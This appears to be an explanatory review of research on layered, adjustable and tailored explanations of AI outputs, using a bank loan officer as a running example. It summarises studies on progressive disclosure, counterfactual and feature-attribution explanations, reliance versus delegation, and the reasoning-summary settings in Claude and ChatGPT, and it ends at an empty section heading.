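# Layered and adjustable AI explanations fitted to users' cognitive style and risk tolerance

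## What it means to fit an explanation to a person

Explainable AI is a branch of research that tries to show people why AI systems produce their outputs. Modern systems learn their rules from data and can end up with millions of internal values that nobody can read as reasons. Researchers have therefore built methods that describe a system's behaviour in terms a person can follow. Many of these methods give everyone the same explanation. Other researchers think this is a mistake because beginners and specialists want different things from an explanation. Two specialists might also want different things if one likes to work through detail and the other doesn't, or if one is more willing to take risks.

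*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that refuses a bank loan to a 32-year-old applicant who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in a current account. This section adds a hypothetical loan officer who sees the system's output before the bank decides. In this version, the AI scores each application between 0 and 1, recommends approval from 0.60 upwards, and gives this one 0.48.

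The officer could get that 0.48, and the same recommendation, with any of three explanations. The shortest would be a single sentence saying that the current account balance is too low. The second would be a ranked list of factors, showing that an average application scores 0.72, the low balance takes away 0.25, the income adds 0.03 and the applicant's age takes away 0.02. The third would be everything the bank has, including the ranked list, the fact that a balance of $14,000 would have led to approval, the conditions under which this holds, some past applicants with similar files, a chart of how the model treats account balances across all applications, and the model's error rate.

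### What the explanations contain

The single sentence and the ranked list are local explanations, because they account for one output. The chart is a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves overall.

The ranked list is also an example of feature attribution, which gives each input (a "feature") its share of the output. A widely used method is SHAP. It starts from the model's average output and adds one contribution per feature until it arrives at the output for the case in hand:

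$$f(x_0) = E[f(X)] + \Phi_1(x_0) + \dots + \Phi_d(x_0)$$

Here $f(x_0)$ is the applicant's score, $E[f(X)]$ is the average score, and each $\Phi$ is the contribution of one of the $d$ features. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model that approximates the complex one near a single case. Attributions can also serve as global explanations. *Knowing (Not) to Know*, a paper on how people hand tasks to AI, plots SHAP contributions over many cases to show a model's general logic.

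The $14,000 figure is a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the output to change. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this form for automated decisions. In its example, a bank turns down an applicant who earns £30,000 and tells them that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. The general form is that the system returned score *p* because certain variables had certain values, and would have returned *p′* if those variables had taken other values and everything else had stayed the same. Ideally the change is as small as possible. But Wachter and colleagues think several different counterfactuals may often help more than the single smallest one, since the smallest change might be to something the applicant can't alter.

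People tend to fill in the gaps in short explanations of this kind. In Günther and colleagues' example, the applicant plans to save $5,000 a year and come back with $14,000 in two years, when she will be 34. She has assumed that being two years older will make no difference, and probably also that $15,000 would do as well as $14,000. Both assumptions may be right if the bank uses a simple model, but either can be wrong if it uses a complicated one, and she can't tell from the counterfactual which sort it uses.

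The ranked list is easy to misread in a similar way. In most models, a SHAP contribution depends on all the features together, so a change in the balance can also shift the contributions of income and age. This means "balance: −0.25" is not necessarily the amount the applicant could recover by saving more.

A short explanation is easier to read partly because it leaves out the conditions under which it is true. In *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, Weld and Bansal (2018) describe this as a central tension between concise and accurate explanations. They propose letting people ask for more detail until they are satisfied with their understanding.

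Günther and colleagues note that Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives a person in the applicant's position a right, in certain circumstances, to a clear and meaningful explanation. Article 13 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it, here the bank, to interpret the output. That duty starts on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems on the Act's high-risk list.

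### Layering, adjustable depth and tailoring

A layered explanation is written at several levels of detail, like the three versions on the loan officer's screen. Layering doesn't determine who picks the level. For example, the bank could print all three versions on one page and let her read as far as she likes.

An explanation has adjustable depth if the user can control its level of detail. A common design is progressive disclosure, where the system shows a short version first and more only when the user asks. In tailoring, the system chooses for the user based on what it knows about them. Tailoring doesn't require layers. For example, a system could show one officer a ranked list and another a few similar past applicants, at the same length.

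The literature uses these words loosely, especially "personalisation". Sokol and Flach (2020), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit All*, use it for explanations that the user adjusts. *Citizen-Led Personalization of User Interfaces* (2024) uses it for the whole field, which it splits into adaptation, which the system drives, and customisation, which the user does. Research on human-computer interaction has older terms for much the same split. As Elahimanesh, Belo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Say It or Grab It?*, an *adaptive* interface infers what to change and when, while the user sets up an *adaptable* one directly.

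Controls and tailoring fail in different ways. A control takes effort to use, because the officer has to notice it, decide that more detail is worth her time and go and get it, perhaps forty times a day. But the system needs no information about her, and Sokol and Flach favour leaving the adjustment to the user because this avoids the difficult task of modelling a person's mind in advance. Tailoring spares the officer the effort but requires such a model, which can be wrong. An expert quoted in *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) thought generative AI flexible enough to suit an explanation to anyone, but another complained that "the AI doesn't really know what my knowledge level is". In mixed designs, the system proposes a version and the user accepts or rejects it.

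A finding in favour of "personalised explanations" may therefore be no evidence for tailoring. If officers do better with a control they operate themselves, that might even be a reason not to base explanations on the system's guesses about them.

Tailoring also comes in a modest form and an ambitious one. The modest form fits the explanation to the person's role. A different paper called *One Explanation Does Not Fit All* (Arya, Bellamy and colleagues, 2019) uses the example of a bank much like the one above. A loan officer wants to see similar people whom the bank approved, to judge whether a recommendation is sound. A rejected applicant wants to know which few factors to change. An executive doesn't much care about individual applicants and wants to know whether the model behaves reasonably overall. Few people would object to giving these three people different explanations, and the system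 has to infer almost nothing. In the IBM demonstration described in *AI Explainability 360* (2021), the visitor picks a role from a menu.

The more ambitious form fits explanations to personal traits. For example, a system might give two loan officers with the same training and the same file different explanations because they think differently or feel differently about risk. This form needs much more evidence to support it.

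### Following advice and handing over the decision

Suppose the AI recommends refusing the loan and the officer, after thinking it over, does so. She has relied on the AI because she followed its advice, though the decision was still hers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) distinguishes reliance from trust, which is an attitude. Reliance is behaviour that an observer can record, and an officer may distrust a system that her job requires her to use.

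Overreliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting its advice when it is right. You can't detect either by counting how often an officer agrees with the AI. If the AI is right nine times in ten, an officer who always agrees will also be right nine times in ten, without distinguishing good advice from bad.

Research on reliance usually assumes that a person can make her own prediction and consults the AI's recommendation before she decides, as *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) states explicitly. Delegation breaks that sequence because the officer marks the application for automatic processing and opens the next file. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes this as handing over responsibility "without knowing how the AI will act". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) defines delegation to include a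 transfer of authority and accountability along with the task. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) distinguishes consulting an AI, having it draft something and letting it act on one's behalf. Drafting is an intermediate case, since an officer who asks for a draft refusal letter can still reject it.

Delegation is the harder test for an explanation, mainly because the AI has not yet produced an output to explain. When the officer decides whether to hand over the file, nobody can show her why this applicant scored 0.48. She has to judge how the AI will do on this case from a global explanation or from explanations of earlier cases.

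She also has to judge how well she would decide without the AI. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes another loan officer, who learns that the AI puts a lot of weight on whether an applicant is a new client, which she had thought unimportant. She begins to wonder whether she is as good at assessing new clients as she believed. The explanation has changed her view of her own ability more than her view of any loan. She will now hand the right files to the AI if her doubt is justified, but otherwise she will give away decisions she would have made better than the AI.

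An officer who reads bad advice alongside the file has some chance of spotting the mistake. If she delegates the file, the mistake reaches the applicant unless somebody else checks. An explanation could therefore make people much better at using advice without improving their choices about what to delegate.

### The traits

Cognitive style is a person's stable way of processing information. In *Analytic and holistic cognitive style as a set of independent manifests*, Lacko, Prošek and colleagues (2023) stress that a style is supposed to describe how someone approaches a problem and shouldn't predict their ability. Psychologists have produced dozens of models of cognitive style, and most share a dimension that runs from wholistic to analytic. A wholistic officer would take in the applicant's file as a whole, while an analytic one would go through it item by item and might be comfortable with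 the ranked list.

*Yes, I Can*, a paper on need for cognition and performance in mental tasks, defines the trait as the "tendency to engage in and enjoy effortful cognitive processing". People low in it save effort where they can, for example by relying on a source's reputation instead of examining the content, while people high in it seek out and enjoy complex problems. We might guess that an officer low in need for cognition would stop at the single sentence and an officer high in it would open every layer.

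Risk tolerance is a person's willingness to accept uncertain outcomes. Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, call it risk preference. Researchers often measure it by asking people whether they are generally willing to take risks or try to avoid them. Psychologists still argue over whether it is one stable trait or a set of habits that differ between, say, money and health. Some researchers count it as a cognitive style. *What Needs Attention?* (2025), on software developers and generative AI, includes attitude to risk among the five styles it borrows from a design method called GenderMag. It is safer to treat risk tolerance and cognitive style separately, because they could call for quite different changes to an explanation.

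A user's risk tolerance is separate from the risk of the task. Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that include its criticality (how bad the consequences of failure are) and its reversibility (how far the result can be undone). The bank can reconsider a mistaken refusal, but it may never recover money lent to someone who can't repay, whether the loan officer is bold or cautious. It's also unclear whether caution should make an officer more or less likely to rely on the system. A cautious officer might refuse to hand a file to a system whose answer she can't see, or she might hand it over because she doesn't want to be the one who gets it wrong.

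### The chain of claims behind tailoring

The case for tailoring explanations to cognitive style and risk tolerance depends on three claims. These traits can be measured, they change how explanations affect people, and a system can use that knowledge to improve people's decisions. Any of these claims can fail while the others hold, so the sections below test them separately.

Measurement fails if an officer's score this month poorly predicts her score next month, or if two tests of the same trait give her conflicting results.

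Tailoring explanations to a trait is justified only if the trait moderates the explanation's effect, meaning that the size or direction of the effect depends on the trait. Officers high in need for cognition might catch more of the AI's errors than their colleagues do, whichever explanation they get. Even if that difference were large, the same explanation could be best for everyone, so the trait would give no reason to tailor.

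Even then, the designer has to decide how the system should respond. Suppose officers low in need for cognition read only the single sentence. A designer could give them just that sentence, since they will read nothing else, or press more detail on them, since they are the people most likely to miss a mistake. *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025) addresses this conflict with a system that learns from each user's feedback and balances what the user prefers against how well the user performs. Any fitted explanation also has to work better than two simpler options, which are to give everyone the best single explanation and to give everyone a control for adjusting the explanation themselves.

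"Improve" also needs a definition, because an explanation can improve one outcome without improving the others. An officer may prefer the one-sentence version and follow the model's good advice slightly more often, yet understand the model no better and delegate the same files as before.

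## Building an explanation in levels

Someone has to write the levels of an explanation before a user, or a system acting for the user, can choose one. This is harder than writing a long explanation and cutting it down, because the short version has to be true by itself and fit with the longer one if the user reads on. Three designs from 2018 to 2024 connect the levels in different ways.

### Showing the result first

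Springer and Whittaker (2018), in *Progressive Disclosure*, studied the E-meter, a web page that rates how positive or negative a piece of writing is on a scale from 0 to 100. The user types at least 100 words about a recent emotional experience. The model is very simple. It uses a list of 600 words, each with a positive or negative weight, and adds up the weights of the ones it finds in the text. It is not very accurate, with an average error of about 16 points.

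The E-meter came in two versions. The document-level version had a single gauge, which filled up and turned green as the text got more positive. The word-level version also coloured each word as the user typed it, so the user could see which words were moving the gauge.

Springer and Whittaker expected people to find the coloured words more helpful. In their first study, 74 people watched animations of both versions and predicted, by a small margin, that the word-level version would be more accurate. After using both, 37 said they would choose the word-level version in future and 37 the plain gauge. They didn't trust either version more than the other.

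Thirteen of the people who preferred the gauge said the colours were distracting, although a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the versions. Nearly a quarter of those who preferred the gauge thought it took the whole text into account while the other version only looked at single words, but both versions ran the same model. The gauge also hid errors that the colours exposed. One participant couldn't get past seeing "isolated", the most negative thought in the text, marked as unimportant. So the shorter explanation was popular partly because it gave people too high an opinion of the system. Springer and Whittaker suggest that traits such as need for cognition might explain why people split so evenly, but they didn't measure any.

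In the second study, 12 students used the gauge. Half saw the coloured words while typing, and the other half saw them only after finishing and pressing a button labelled "How was this rating calculated?" Several students wanted the system to colour only a few emotionally heavy words. One wanted more explanation and tried to press the button again, hoping for "bullet points to tell me why it works the way it does".

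Springer and Whittaker turned this into a longer sequence, in which each press of the button adds a level:

1. The user first sees only the rating.
2. One press brings up a sentence explaining that the rating comes from the positive and negative weights of the words.
3. Another press shows the few words that contributed most.
4. The next shows the remaining words.
5. Further presses describe how the researchers collected the data, or summarise the model.

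They sketch a similar order for a medical system. The patient's risk score comes first, with a short explanatory sentence, then the factors that contributed most, then similar patients, and finally a tool for editing the patient's details to see how the score changes.

The idea of progressive disclosure comes from early word processors, which hid advanced controls so that beginners would make fewer mistakes. Hiding a control that a beginner doesn't need yet does little harm, but an explanation that hides a fact that changes what the visible part means may badly mislead her. The two studies didn't test the full sequence, since no participant got further than one press. They provide evidence about what people prefer and how they react to detail, but they didn't measure whether the detail improves people's decisions.

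### Following a chain of reasons

In *Explanation as a process*, Finzel, Tafler and colleagues (2021) built levels of explanation from follow-up questions. They used a small system that had learned two rules from examples, that carnivores "track down" herbivores and that herbivores "track down" plants. The user can make three kinds of request.

In a global request, the user asks what "tracks down" means, and the system answers with the general rules. In a local request, she asks about one case, such as why Bobby tracks down a dandelion, and the system answers that Bobby is a herbivore and a dandelion is a plant. In a drill-down request, she asks why one of those reasons is true. For example, Bobby is a herbivore because he is a rabbit and rabbits are herbivores. She can keep asking why until she reaches a fact that the system started with, such as Bobby being a rabbit, and can then ask for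 a picture.

This works because the system has to prove each of its conclusions. It stores the proof as a tree, with the conclusion at the top and the reasons for it underneath. A local explanation of a conclusion $q$ is one step of that proof:

$$q \leftarrow B_1, B_2, \dots, B_n$$

Here $B_1$ to $B_n$ are the reasons, and each follows from the learned rules together with the system's background knowledge. To go a level deeper, the system picks one reason, say $B_1$, treats it as the new $q$ and looks up the reasons for it. The user can also go back up the tree.

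The levels can't contradict each other because they are all parts of one proof, with the short answer at the top. But the method needs a model made of rules like these, and many models aren't. Suppose the loan officer's system takes 0.25 off a score for a low balance and she asks why. If the system fitted its weights to thousands of past loans, the only further explanation is the data. Finzel and colleagues hoped to extend their method to neural networks, but they published a proof of concept in a toy domain and had not yet tested it on users.

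### Starting with a simple rule and correcting it

If a model isn't made of readable rules, an explanation usually has to approximate it. One simple rule for all cases is easy to remember but often wrong. A local explanation for each case is more accurate, but its numbers change every time, so people learn little from one case that they can use on the next.

As a compromise, Bo, Hao and Lim (2024) proposed in *Incremental XAI* to teach one rule for typical cases and then add corrections for special ones. They compared this to physics lessons, where students learn Newton's mechanics first and relativity later.

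Their main example is an AI that predicts house prices from the number of bathrooms, the living area, a quality grade and the age of the house. The explanation multiplies each of these by a rate and adds up the results:

$$\tilde{y} = \begin{cases} \sum_r w_r\, x_r & \text{for a typical house} \\[4pt] \sum_r (w_r + \Delta w_r)\, x_r & \text{for a special house} \end{cases}$$

In this formula, $\tilde{y}$ is the explanation's estimate of what the AI will predict, $x_r$ is the house's value on attribute $r$, $w_r$ is the basic rate for that attribute, and $\Delta w_r$ is the correction. One term is a fixed amount, for which $x_r$ is always 1.

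Take living area. For typical houses, each thousand square feet adds $95,000 to the estimate. Houses of 2,500 square feet or more are special, and for them the correction is another $120,000 per thousand. The living area of two houses then contributes:

- **2,000 square feet:** 2 × $95,000 = $190,000
- **3,000 square feet:** (3 × $95,000) + (3 × $120,000) = $285,000 + $360,000 = $645,000

The correction applies to the whole area of the larger house, including the first 2,500 square feet. Taken alone, this term would jump by $300,000 when a house reached the boundary. The other terms, including the fixed amount, have their own corrections, which can offset the jump.

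An algorithm finds the boundary and the rates. It tries splitting the houses at different values of each attribute, fits rates on both sides of the split, and keeps the split that leaves the smallest error. The larger group becomes the typical one. While fitting the rates, the algorithm tries to make this quantity as small as possible:

$$\sum_k (\tilde{y}_k - \hat{y}_k)^2 + \lambda \sum_r |\Delta w_r|$$

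The first part adds up the squared differences between the explanation's estimate and the AI's actual prediction, $\hat{y}_k$, over all the houses. The second part penalizes corrections, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. A correction remains only if the accuracy it adds to the explanation outweighs the penalty, so people should have fewer numbers to remember.

This makes the explanation somewhat less accurate. On average, a single rule for all houses differed from the AI's prediction by $68,400, and the rule with corrections differed by $53,800. Two unrelated rules, one for each group of houses, were slightly closer, at $48,500. Local explanations were the most accurate, at $32,400.

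Bo and colleagues then tested whether people could learn from these explanations. Each of 160 participants saw one of the four types and estimated what the AI would predict for 30 houses, first without the explanation on screen and then with it. Without it, people who had learned the single rule were off by $270,100 on average, compared with $172,600 for everyone else. On special houses, people who had learned either the corrections or the two separate rules came about $105,000 closer to the AI's predictions than people who had seen local explanations.

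The corrections saved people time but didn't help them understand the AI better than two separate rules did. People who learned the corrections or the single rule took about 47 seconds per estimate, and the others took about 56. Participants rated all four types as about equally helpful, so their ratings were a poor guide to how much they had learned.

Another 336 people failed the study's screening questions, which checked whether they could interpret and use the rates. The results therefore describe only the minority who could already do the arithmetic. The study measured only understanding, and Bo and colleagues left the effect on people's decisions for later work.

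### When the short version misleads

A short explanation can leave out a fact that changes the estimate. In the house example, someone who has learned only the typical rate will think 3,000 square feet of living area contributes $285,000, but the figure in the full explanation is $645,000. That rate is correct for most houses, but she has no way of knowing this house is an exception.

*Better Together?* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024) studied an explanation built in levels. It described an algorithm that a company had developed to predict the job prospects of unemployed people in Austria, though the employment agency never put it into live use. The explanation consisted of 36 printed cards, each of which answered one question about the algorithm. The cards covered its data, workings, use and context at three levels of detail. Of the 43 participants, none of whom had technical expertise,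 12 worked alone and the rest in eight groups. All started with the base cards and could ask for any of the others.

One task was to work out whether the algorithm would rate a fictional job-seeker's chances as high, medium or low. The base cards gave rough weights for features such as age and education, which were enough for an estimate. To calculate the score, people needed the actual weights, which were on a deeper card. None of the eight groups calculated it, although people working alone often did. In one group, a participant asked why the general weighting differed from the exact calculation and said that it didn't make sense to them. Others in the group estimated the answer by comparing the job-seeker with someone whose score they already had.

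Schmude and colleagues concluded that the levels had obscured the weights in this case, although the simpler cards had helped elsewhere. Putting everything on the first level wouldn't have been an easy solution, because some participants already found the cards overwhelming.

What people read may also have affected whether they wanted the agency to use the algorithm. In one group, a supporter turned against the algorithm after seeing how it weighted sex and caring duties, and two other members also switched to opposing it. Another group read mostly about the data, and three of its four members switched from opposing the algorithm to supporting it. The second group had other reasons to change their minds, including a wish to agree with each other, so we can't attribute the difference to the cards alone.

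A detailed version can also appear to contradict the short one even when the two are consistent. Four of the 12 students in Springer and Whittaker's second study thought that the gauge and the coloured words disagreed. One saw more green words than red, but the gauge was slightly negative. The student had assumed that every word counted equally, but a strongly negative word such as "upset" could outweigh several mildly positive ones. The student worked this out after some thought, but a sentence about weights would have prevented the confusion.

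The model treated the word "I" as slightly negative. Several students took this for a mistake, although earlier research had linked frequent use of "I" to depression and low mood. More detail can therefore make people doubt a system when it is right.

The rule with corrections avoids some of this confusion by showing the correction next to the basic rate, so people can see how the levels fit together. The job-prospects cards showed rough weights in one place and exact weights in another, so people had to reconcile them on their own.

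### Reading too much into an easy explanation

People can also misread a short version that is accurate. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues showed 200 people four explanations of models that predict the risk of a chronic disease. The explanations were a chart ranking the features by importance, a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary, a counterfactual, and the complete model written as an equation or a decision tree.

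For each explanation, participants judged one statement that could be decided from the explanation and one that could not. They could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer". For the statements that could be decided, 85% answered correctly with the map, 68% with the chart, 53% with the counterfactual and 50% with the complete model.

They did much worse when the right answer was "cannot infer". Even with the counterfactual, which had the best result, only 39% were right, little better than picking one of three answers at random. With the chart, people tended to draw conclusions about whether a feature raises or lowers someone's risk, although the chart only ranks the features. With the map, they tended to assume that the two features shown were the most important, but the researchers had picked them at random from the features the model used. People who misread the chart were more confident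 than people who realised they couldn't infer the answer from it.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that the explanations people understand most easily are also the ones they misread most readily, but the evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. The complete model was among the hardest to understand, yet in the main analysis people didn't misread the chart or the map reliably more often than the model. They did so only with the counterfactual. The study better supports the narrower claim that understanding what an explanation contains does little to stop people reading more into it. Participants who did well on the statements testing understanding did no better on those testing misreading.

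This is a problem for progressive disclosure, which depends on people noticing that they need to know more. Someone who has confidently misread the first level has no reason to open the next. Xuan and colleagues recommend stating an explanation's limits. For example, the loan officer's single sentence about the low balance could add that a higher balance might not be enough for approval. That would lengthen the short version, but she would know when to read on.

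### How finely to break advice down

Designers often break an AI's output into smaller pieces in the hope that people will catch more of its mistakes. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested this on 240 non-professionals with some experience of buying or evaluating used cars. Each participant judged whether the asking prices in 16 online listings were reasonable or too high.

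The AI model GPT-5.1 gave three verdicts on each price, one based on the photos, one on the technical specifications, and one on both together. Half the participants saw only the combined verdict, and the other half saw all three. Within each half, some participants also got a short written explanation with every verdict, which made four groups of 60.

The researchers chose the listings so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time, whether the photo and specification verdicts agreed or disagreed. Agreement therefore didn't make the AI more likely to be right.

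| What participants saw | Correct decisions | Followed the AI when it was right | Overruled the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 61.8% | 68% | 44% |
| All three verdicts | 63.1% | 72% | 36% |
| Combined verdict, with explanation | 63.9% | 72% | 40% |
| All three verdicts, with explanations | 66.9% | 77% | 35% |

People who saw more decided correctly more often, but they did so by agreeing with the AI more often. Showing the separate verdicts raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7% and lowered the share of wrong advice that they overruled from 41.9% to 35.8%, averaged over the groups with and without explanations. Someone who always agreed with the AI would have scored 75%, higher than any of the four groups.

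The separate verdicts improved accuracy by about 2.2 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.074), but the experiment was too small to detect a difference of that size reliably. The written explanations improved accuracy by about 2.9 points, which was significant on the planned one-sided test (p = 0.025). They made people follow correct advice more often without clearly reducing how often people overruled wrong advice. But Mishra and colleagues found no evidence that the explanations helped people tell good advice from bad.

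When the separate verdicts on a listing agreed, seeing them raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 70.8% to 80.0%, but cut the share of wrong advice they overruled from 37.5% to 25.0%. When the verdicts disagreed, seeing them made almost no difference to either figure. People seem to have treated agreement as confirmation, although both verdicts came from the same model and could easily share a mistake. A loan officer might react the same way if separate assessments of an applicant's income and account history both recommended refusal.

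The experiment is a limited guide to layered explanations. In a real system, disagreement between the parts might be a useful warning, but the researchers deliberately removed that possibility. Participants never found out whether they had been right, so they couldn't learn which signals to trust. The separate verdicts were on screen from the start, and the results might differ for people who had asked to see them. Participants also always made the final decision themselves, so the experiment studied reliance but didn't test delegation.

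Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict, and explaining the conflict instead of giving each side's case separately. The first change would remove the false reassurance, but it might not help people catch more errors, because the participants who saw a conflict in this experiment made no more use of it than those who didn't.

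## Letting the user set the depth

When an explanation has several levels, the simplest arrangement is to let the user pick one for each case. The system still needs a default for when she doesn't choose.

### Five kinds of control

The table shows how five common controls would work for the loan officer. Many products combine them.

| Control | What the officer does | What the system does | If she does nothing |
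|---|---|---|---|
| Button | Presses "Why?" next to the score of 0.48 | Adds the next level, such as the ranked list | She sees only the score |
| Expandable sections | Opens a heading that interests her | Unfolds the text under that heading | She sees the headings and any section the designer left open |
| Slider or named levels | Picks a level, such as "brief" or "full" | Shows the whole explanation at that level | She gets the level the designer chose as standard |
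| Follow-up questions | Asks, for example, why the balance matters so much | Answers that question | She gets only the first answer |
| Stored preference | Picks a level once, in her settings | Uses it for every later file | She gets the supplier's setting, or the bank's |

A button for more detail is easy to understand, but the user has to press it again on every file. Expandable sections let her go straight to one topic if the headings are clear. Named levels are quick to choose but imprecise, since "full" shows everything when she may have wanted one fact. Follow-up questions are the most precise, but she has to know what to ask. A stored preference only has to be set once, but it also applies to files she didn't have in mind when she set it. If she chose "brief" during a week of routine applications, she will still get the brief version when an unusual one arrives.

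Springer and Whittaker defend explanation on request partly because people in ordinary conversation explain themselves when the situation calls for it. In *Progressive Disclosure: From Training Wheels to Week-Long AI Agents* (2026), the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen cites four decades of evidence that hiding rarely used software features helps novices learn faster and make fewer errors, while experts need only one extra click. This evidence concerns software features and may not apply to explanations.

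### Whether hiding detail reduces workload

Anik and Bunt (2026), in *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, tested whether people find a long explanation less tiring when they can open it piece by piece. The study had 32 participants. The explanations described the data used to train an AI system, including how its makers had collected it, what it contained and what they meant it for. The four versions were either summaries or detailed explanations, shown either all at once or with progressive disclosure, which lets readers open one part at a time. Participants used the explanations to assess AI systems, then filled in questionnaires and gave interviews.

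The detailed versions made people trust the system more, see it as fairer, and feel they understood it better. People preferred these versions even though they increased workload. Progressive disclosure didn't reliably reduce the workload, but it made people feel they had learned more.

Anik and Bunt (2026) sound more worried when they discuss these results in *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI*. Workload was only moderate even with the detailed versions, at 3.5 on a seven-point scale, so progressive disclosure may not have had much workload to reduce. Anik and Bunt are more concerned that participants felt they understood the system better but may not have. They had tested actual understanding by asking participants to list the system's strengths and weaknesses, then judging the lists' accuracy. They consider this a weak test because participants drew different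 but defensible conclusions from the same information.

Participants also read some parts of the detailed explanations and skipped others. The researchers suspect that some people looked for whatever supported their first impression, which would leave them more confident but no better informed. The summaries sometimes left people doubtful and without enough detail to reason about the system.

With 32 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest reduction in workload. A project page by Anik, *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, describes the same study differently, reporting that progressive disclosure brought the workload of detailed explanations down to about that of summaries and that people preferred the summaries. The paper's abstract and the later discussion agree with each other and contradict the page on both points, so they are the better guide.

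One reason progressive disclosure might not save effort is that deciding what to open takes effort too. *SelfIE* (2024) found this with assembly instructions, which aren't AI explanations but pose a similar choice. People who could explore the instructions freely reported an average workload of 66 out of 100, compared with 51 for conventional instructions. Some kept asking themselves which part would be easiest to assemble next, or how to get through the material faster. Yet 13 of the 21 participants viewed the extra effort positively, and one accepted it "because that is my preferred way of doing the assembly".

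Too much detail can also be tiring. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), a study of breast cancer care, found that concise and visually clear explanations did most to reduce mental effort, while a more complex and detailed version increased it. Designers therefore have no simple rule for setting the level of detail based on workload. The loan officer might find both a long explanation and a set of closed sections tiring, for different reasons, and still prefer either to a single sentence.

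### Whether a button changes trust

*AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments* (Smith, Bedoya and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study that compared an explanation opened by a button with one that was always on screen. The study was for In the Moment, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA on whether people are more willing to delegate to an AI that decides as they would.

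The 263 participants were civilians with no medical training. Each read a scenario about casualties and chose which of two to treat. They then read a similar scenario in which a simulated AI had made either the same kind of choice or the opposite one, and rated how much they trusted the AI. In one group, 85 people had to press a button to see an explanation of the AI's choice. Another 81 saw the explanation automatically, and the other 97 got no explanation.

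Smith and colleagues report the results as odds ratios. A ratio below 1 means that a group was less likely than the group with the button to give a higher trust rating.

| Compared with the button | When the AI chose differently | When the AI chose the same |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation shown automatically | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| No explanation | 0.64 | 0.90 |

The first column comes directly from their analysis, and the second from combining their estimates. Showing the explanation automatically made no detectable difference (p = 0.82), though the true ratio in the first column could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6. Trust was lower without an explanation, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.10). Agreement had the clearest effect. Among people with the button, the odds of a higher rating were 1.87 times as high when the AI had made the same choice they had (p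 = 0.02).

In the pilot by Smith and colleagues, removing the explanation lowered trust more when the AI had disagreed with people than when it had agreed, but the difference could be chance (p = 0.36). The pilot therefore doesn't support their conclusion that explanations mattered most to people who already agreed with the AI, or the opposite conclusion.

Smith and colleagues don't report how many people pressed the button, which makes the comparison hard to interpret. If nearly everyone pressed it, the two groups read the same explanation and should have given similar ratings. If hardly anyone did, the similar ratings would suggest that the explanation had little effect. The pilot didn't measure workload either. Participants made their own triage choices before they saw the AI's, and afterwards only rated it, so the results don't show whether a button changes what people decide or delegate.

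The same paper recommends "layered, adjustable explanations that support varied cognitive styles and risk tolerances". The pilot tested neither trait, so this remains a design proposal.

### What Claude and ChatGPT show

Everyday AI assistants now have depth settings, but most of these control how much work the model does and only indirectly affect what the user learns about the answer.

In Claude, Anthropic's assistant, the user chooses an effort level, from Low to Max, in a menu next to the send button. According to Anthropic's *Change the model, effort, and thinking settings*, higher effort makes responses more thorough but slower, and uses up the user's allowance faster. Users who don't choose a level get the one marked "Default", unless an administrator has set a different starting level for the organisation. A loan officer who picked Max should get a more carefully worked-out answer,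 but not necessarily more reasons for it.

To see reasons, she would open the "Thinking" section above the response. Anthropic suggests reading it to check how Claude reached a conclusion, but the text is a summary. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*, a different model writes it, and no setting returns the original reasoning. Anthropic says the summary keeps the key ideas, but the user can't check this against the original. The section may also stop early, with a notice, if safety systems flag part of the reasoning as risky.

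When Anthropic introduced extended thinking, it showed Claude's reasoning "in raw form", partly because this made answers easier to understand and check. It now shows summaries instead, and gives preventing misuse as one reason.

When developers build their own products on newer Claude models, such as Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic leaves out the reasoning summary unless they ask for it. If a bank built its loan tool on one of these models and kept the default, its officers would have no summary to open.

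OpenAI has a similar arrangement for developers. Its guide *Reasoning models*, written for GPT-5.5, explains that the company doesn't expose the raw reasoning but returns a summary only if the developer requests one. Some models offer a concise summary and others a detailed one. This setting is separate from reasoning effort, which defaults to medium on GPT-5.5, so a developer can request high effort and a short summary.

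One of the guide's examples is a question about the capital of France. The summary is several times longer than the answer, and most of it is about whether to be brief or to add "a hint of that charm". Its only evidence for the answer is that the fact is well known. A detailed account of how a model composed a reply may therefore not help anyone check whether the reply is right.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT users can choose how much GPT-6 thinks, with the available levels varying by subscription and workspace. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI said that ChatGPT always showed a trace of its thinking if the user had selected Thinking mode, but might show none if the system had switched to that mode automatically and the reasoning was brief.

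These summaries can mislead because they may omit part of the reasoning, or because the reasoning itself may omit something that influenced the answer. The officer's ranked list has a safeguard, since its SHAP contributions have to add up to the score, but no such calculation links a reasoning summary to the answer.

### What people who use agents need to see

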